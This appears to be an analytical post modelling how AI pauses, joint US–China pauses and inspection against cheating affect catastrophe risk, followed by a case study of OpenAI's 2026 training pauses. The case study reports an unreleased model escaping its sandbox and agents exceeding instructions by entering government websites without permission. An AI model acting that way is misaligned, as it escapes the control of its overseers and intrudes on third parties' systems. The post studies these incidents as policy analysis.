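If the first country to finish ends the danger, the last two rules make things worse than an unrestrained race. They reduce the risk from American AI alone from 75% to 65% and 68%. But they slow America most towards the end, when AI is most dangerous, so China catches up and both countries spend longer with very powerful systems. Fixed shares of compute spread the delay over the whole period and do much better.

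This is a problem for Amodei's waiting period, which works the same way as the rule about older models but on a smaller scale. Lifland supports waiting periods and wants longer ones, but has estimated how long they delay AI, not how they affect the risk when China keeps racing. Lifland also prefers limits on research compute to rules that block models at certain capability levels, which is consistent with Gan's ranking.

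The percentages themselves deserve little trust, because the 18 months, the 75% risk without any pacing, the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time are judgments from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months, that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed, and that Chinese safety research progresses at half the American rate.

Gan's estimate of how useful a pause would be is also partly an assumption. Gan set the value of safety research so that a twelve-month pause, with research compute frozen and safety work continuing at its ordinary rate, would cut the American risk from 75% to 40%. The AI Futures Project had suggested 40% for a different policy, in which outside assessors cap each company's risk. By Gan's formulas, if America also moved its research compute into safety for that year, every later stage of development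 would be about 89% less dangerous. Nobody knows whether a year of alignment research would reduce the danger by anything like that much.

The risk depends heavily on what happens after the first country finishes. The left-hand column assumes that the winner somehow ends the danger from its rival's AI, perhaps by defending against it. Without that assumption, in the right-hand column, an American pause alone reduces the risk only from 99% to 94%, because China still builds the same dangerous systems later. The finding that a rule can make one country's AI safer but the world less safe depends on the same assumption. In the right-hand column, neither the risk ceiling nor the rule about older models leads to a higher risk than an unrestrained race.

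### Pausing together

In Gan's model, a joint pause of twelve months leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, hardly better than the 29% if America pauses alone. But a joint pause can last longer, because America can't pause alone for more than twelve months without China overtaking it. A joint pause of 24 months reduces the risk to 7%, and one of 36 months reduces it to 2.3%. If the first country to finish does not end the danger, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is still 79%.

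A country that agrees to pause can also cheat. Companies would keep buying chips during the pause, so a secret programme that started later would have more compute and take less time to reach the frozen frontier, even though the gap had not changed. China's catch-up time would fall from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. An inspection system that took ten months to discover cheating would be fast enough at first, but too slow a year into the pause.

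Gan works out how much inspection would deter cheating. Suppose an honest pause is worth 2.5 to each country, successful cheating 3.2, and an open race 1.0. If inspectors catch a cheat, the race resumes and the cheat gets 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. As the catch-up time shrinks, reaching 32% takes more intensive and expensive inspection. A country gains 1.5 from the agreement, so it won't spend more than that on inspection.

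| Months into the pause | China's catch-up time if it cheats | Cost of enough inspection, per country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after almost 19 months. It would last about 32 months if inspection cost half as much, and could not start if inspection cost twice as much. If the countries also agreed to do equal safety research, and inspectors could check this cheaply, it would last about 25 months. These durations come from payoffs chosen for illustration by Gan, who admits no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The 32% is only enough to make cheating a bad bet, so a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

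In the AI Futures Project's international plan, America and China pause for five years, from 2035 to 2040. By Gan's figures, that is far too long unless inspection becomes much cheaper or the agreement changes. An obvious change would be to limit the growth of compute as well, since that growth shortens the catch-up time.

The same arithmetic applies to American companies, which are much closer to one another than America is to China. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. That is too fast for an agreement to start at the basic cost of inspection, but one could start at half that cost. Amodei's embedded evaluators don't slow anyone down themselves, but they could lower that cost enough for rivals to check that the others have slowed.

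China would also have to believe the offer was sincere. Chinese experts quoted in the state newspaper Global Times saw no real conflict between Americans who want to slow down and those who don't, because in their view both want to contain China.

### OpenAI's two pauses

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its *sandbox*, the isolated system in which developers test a model. *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (Miranda 2026) reports that the pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra.

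In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by getting into government websites without permission, and it paused training again. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. On 28 September the company held back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour.

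The two pauses add up to about 25 days. If OpenAI had made no progress in that time, it would have lost about one point on Epoch AI's index at the current pace. The uncertainty in a single model's score can be five times as large, so public scores can't show whether rivals gained. Twenty-five days is a small part of the year China would need to catch up. The delay could matter against Anthropic, but Anthropic was already slightly ahead before the first pause. OpenAI therefore had no lead to use for safety work, and it stopped because something had gone wrong.

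The cancelled release probably set OpenAI back more. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, according to the Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Parrack estimates that failed training runs, pauses and the cancelled release together set the company back by weeks to months. But Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had so many customers in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company short of compute loses less by delaying a product than one with spare capacity.

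Rivals did not clearly rush to take advantage. Siegler (2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*) compared the mood in August to a yellow flag in Formula One, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, but noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a coordinated pause with staff, although agreement among rivals looked difficult. Less than two weeks later, he told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, according to Stanciuc (2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

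OpenAI used the time to make engineering fixes of the sort that can be made in a few weeks. It now runs frontier training without live internet access and can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The two-week pause in August had not been long enough to prevent the September incidents, and neither pause was long enough to make much progress on understanding why the agents misbehaved.

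Parrack suggests that a steadier pace might not slow America down, just as a runner who starts too fast finishes later. OpenAI's autumn partly supports this, since haste did delay the company. It is harder to say whether a slower company would have avoided the same failures, because OpenAI had already slowed down once when the second set of failures came to light.
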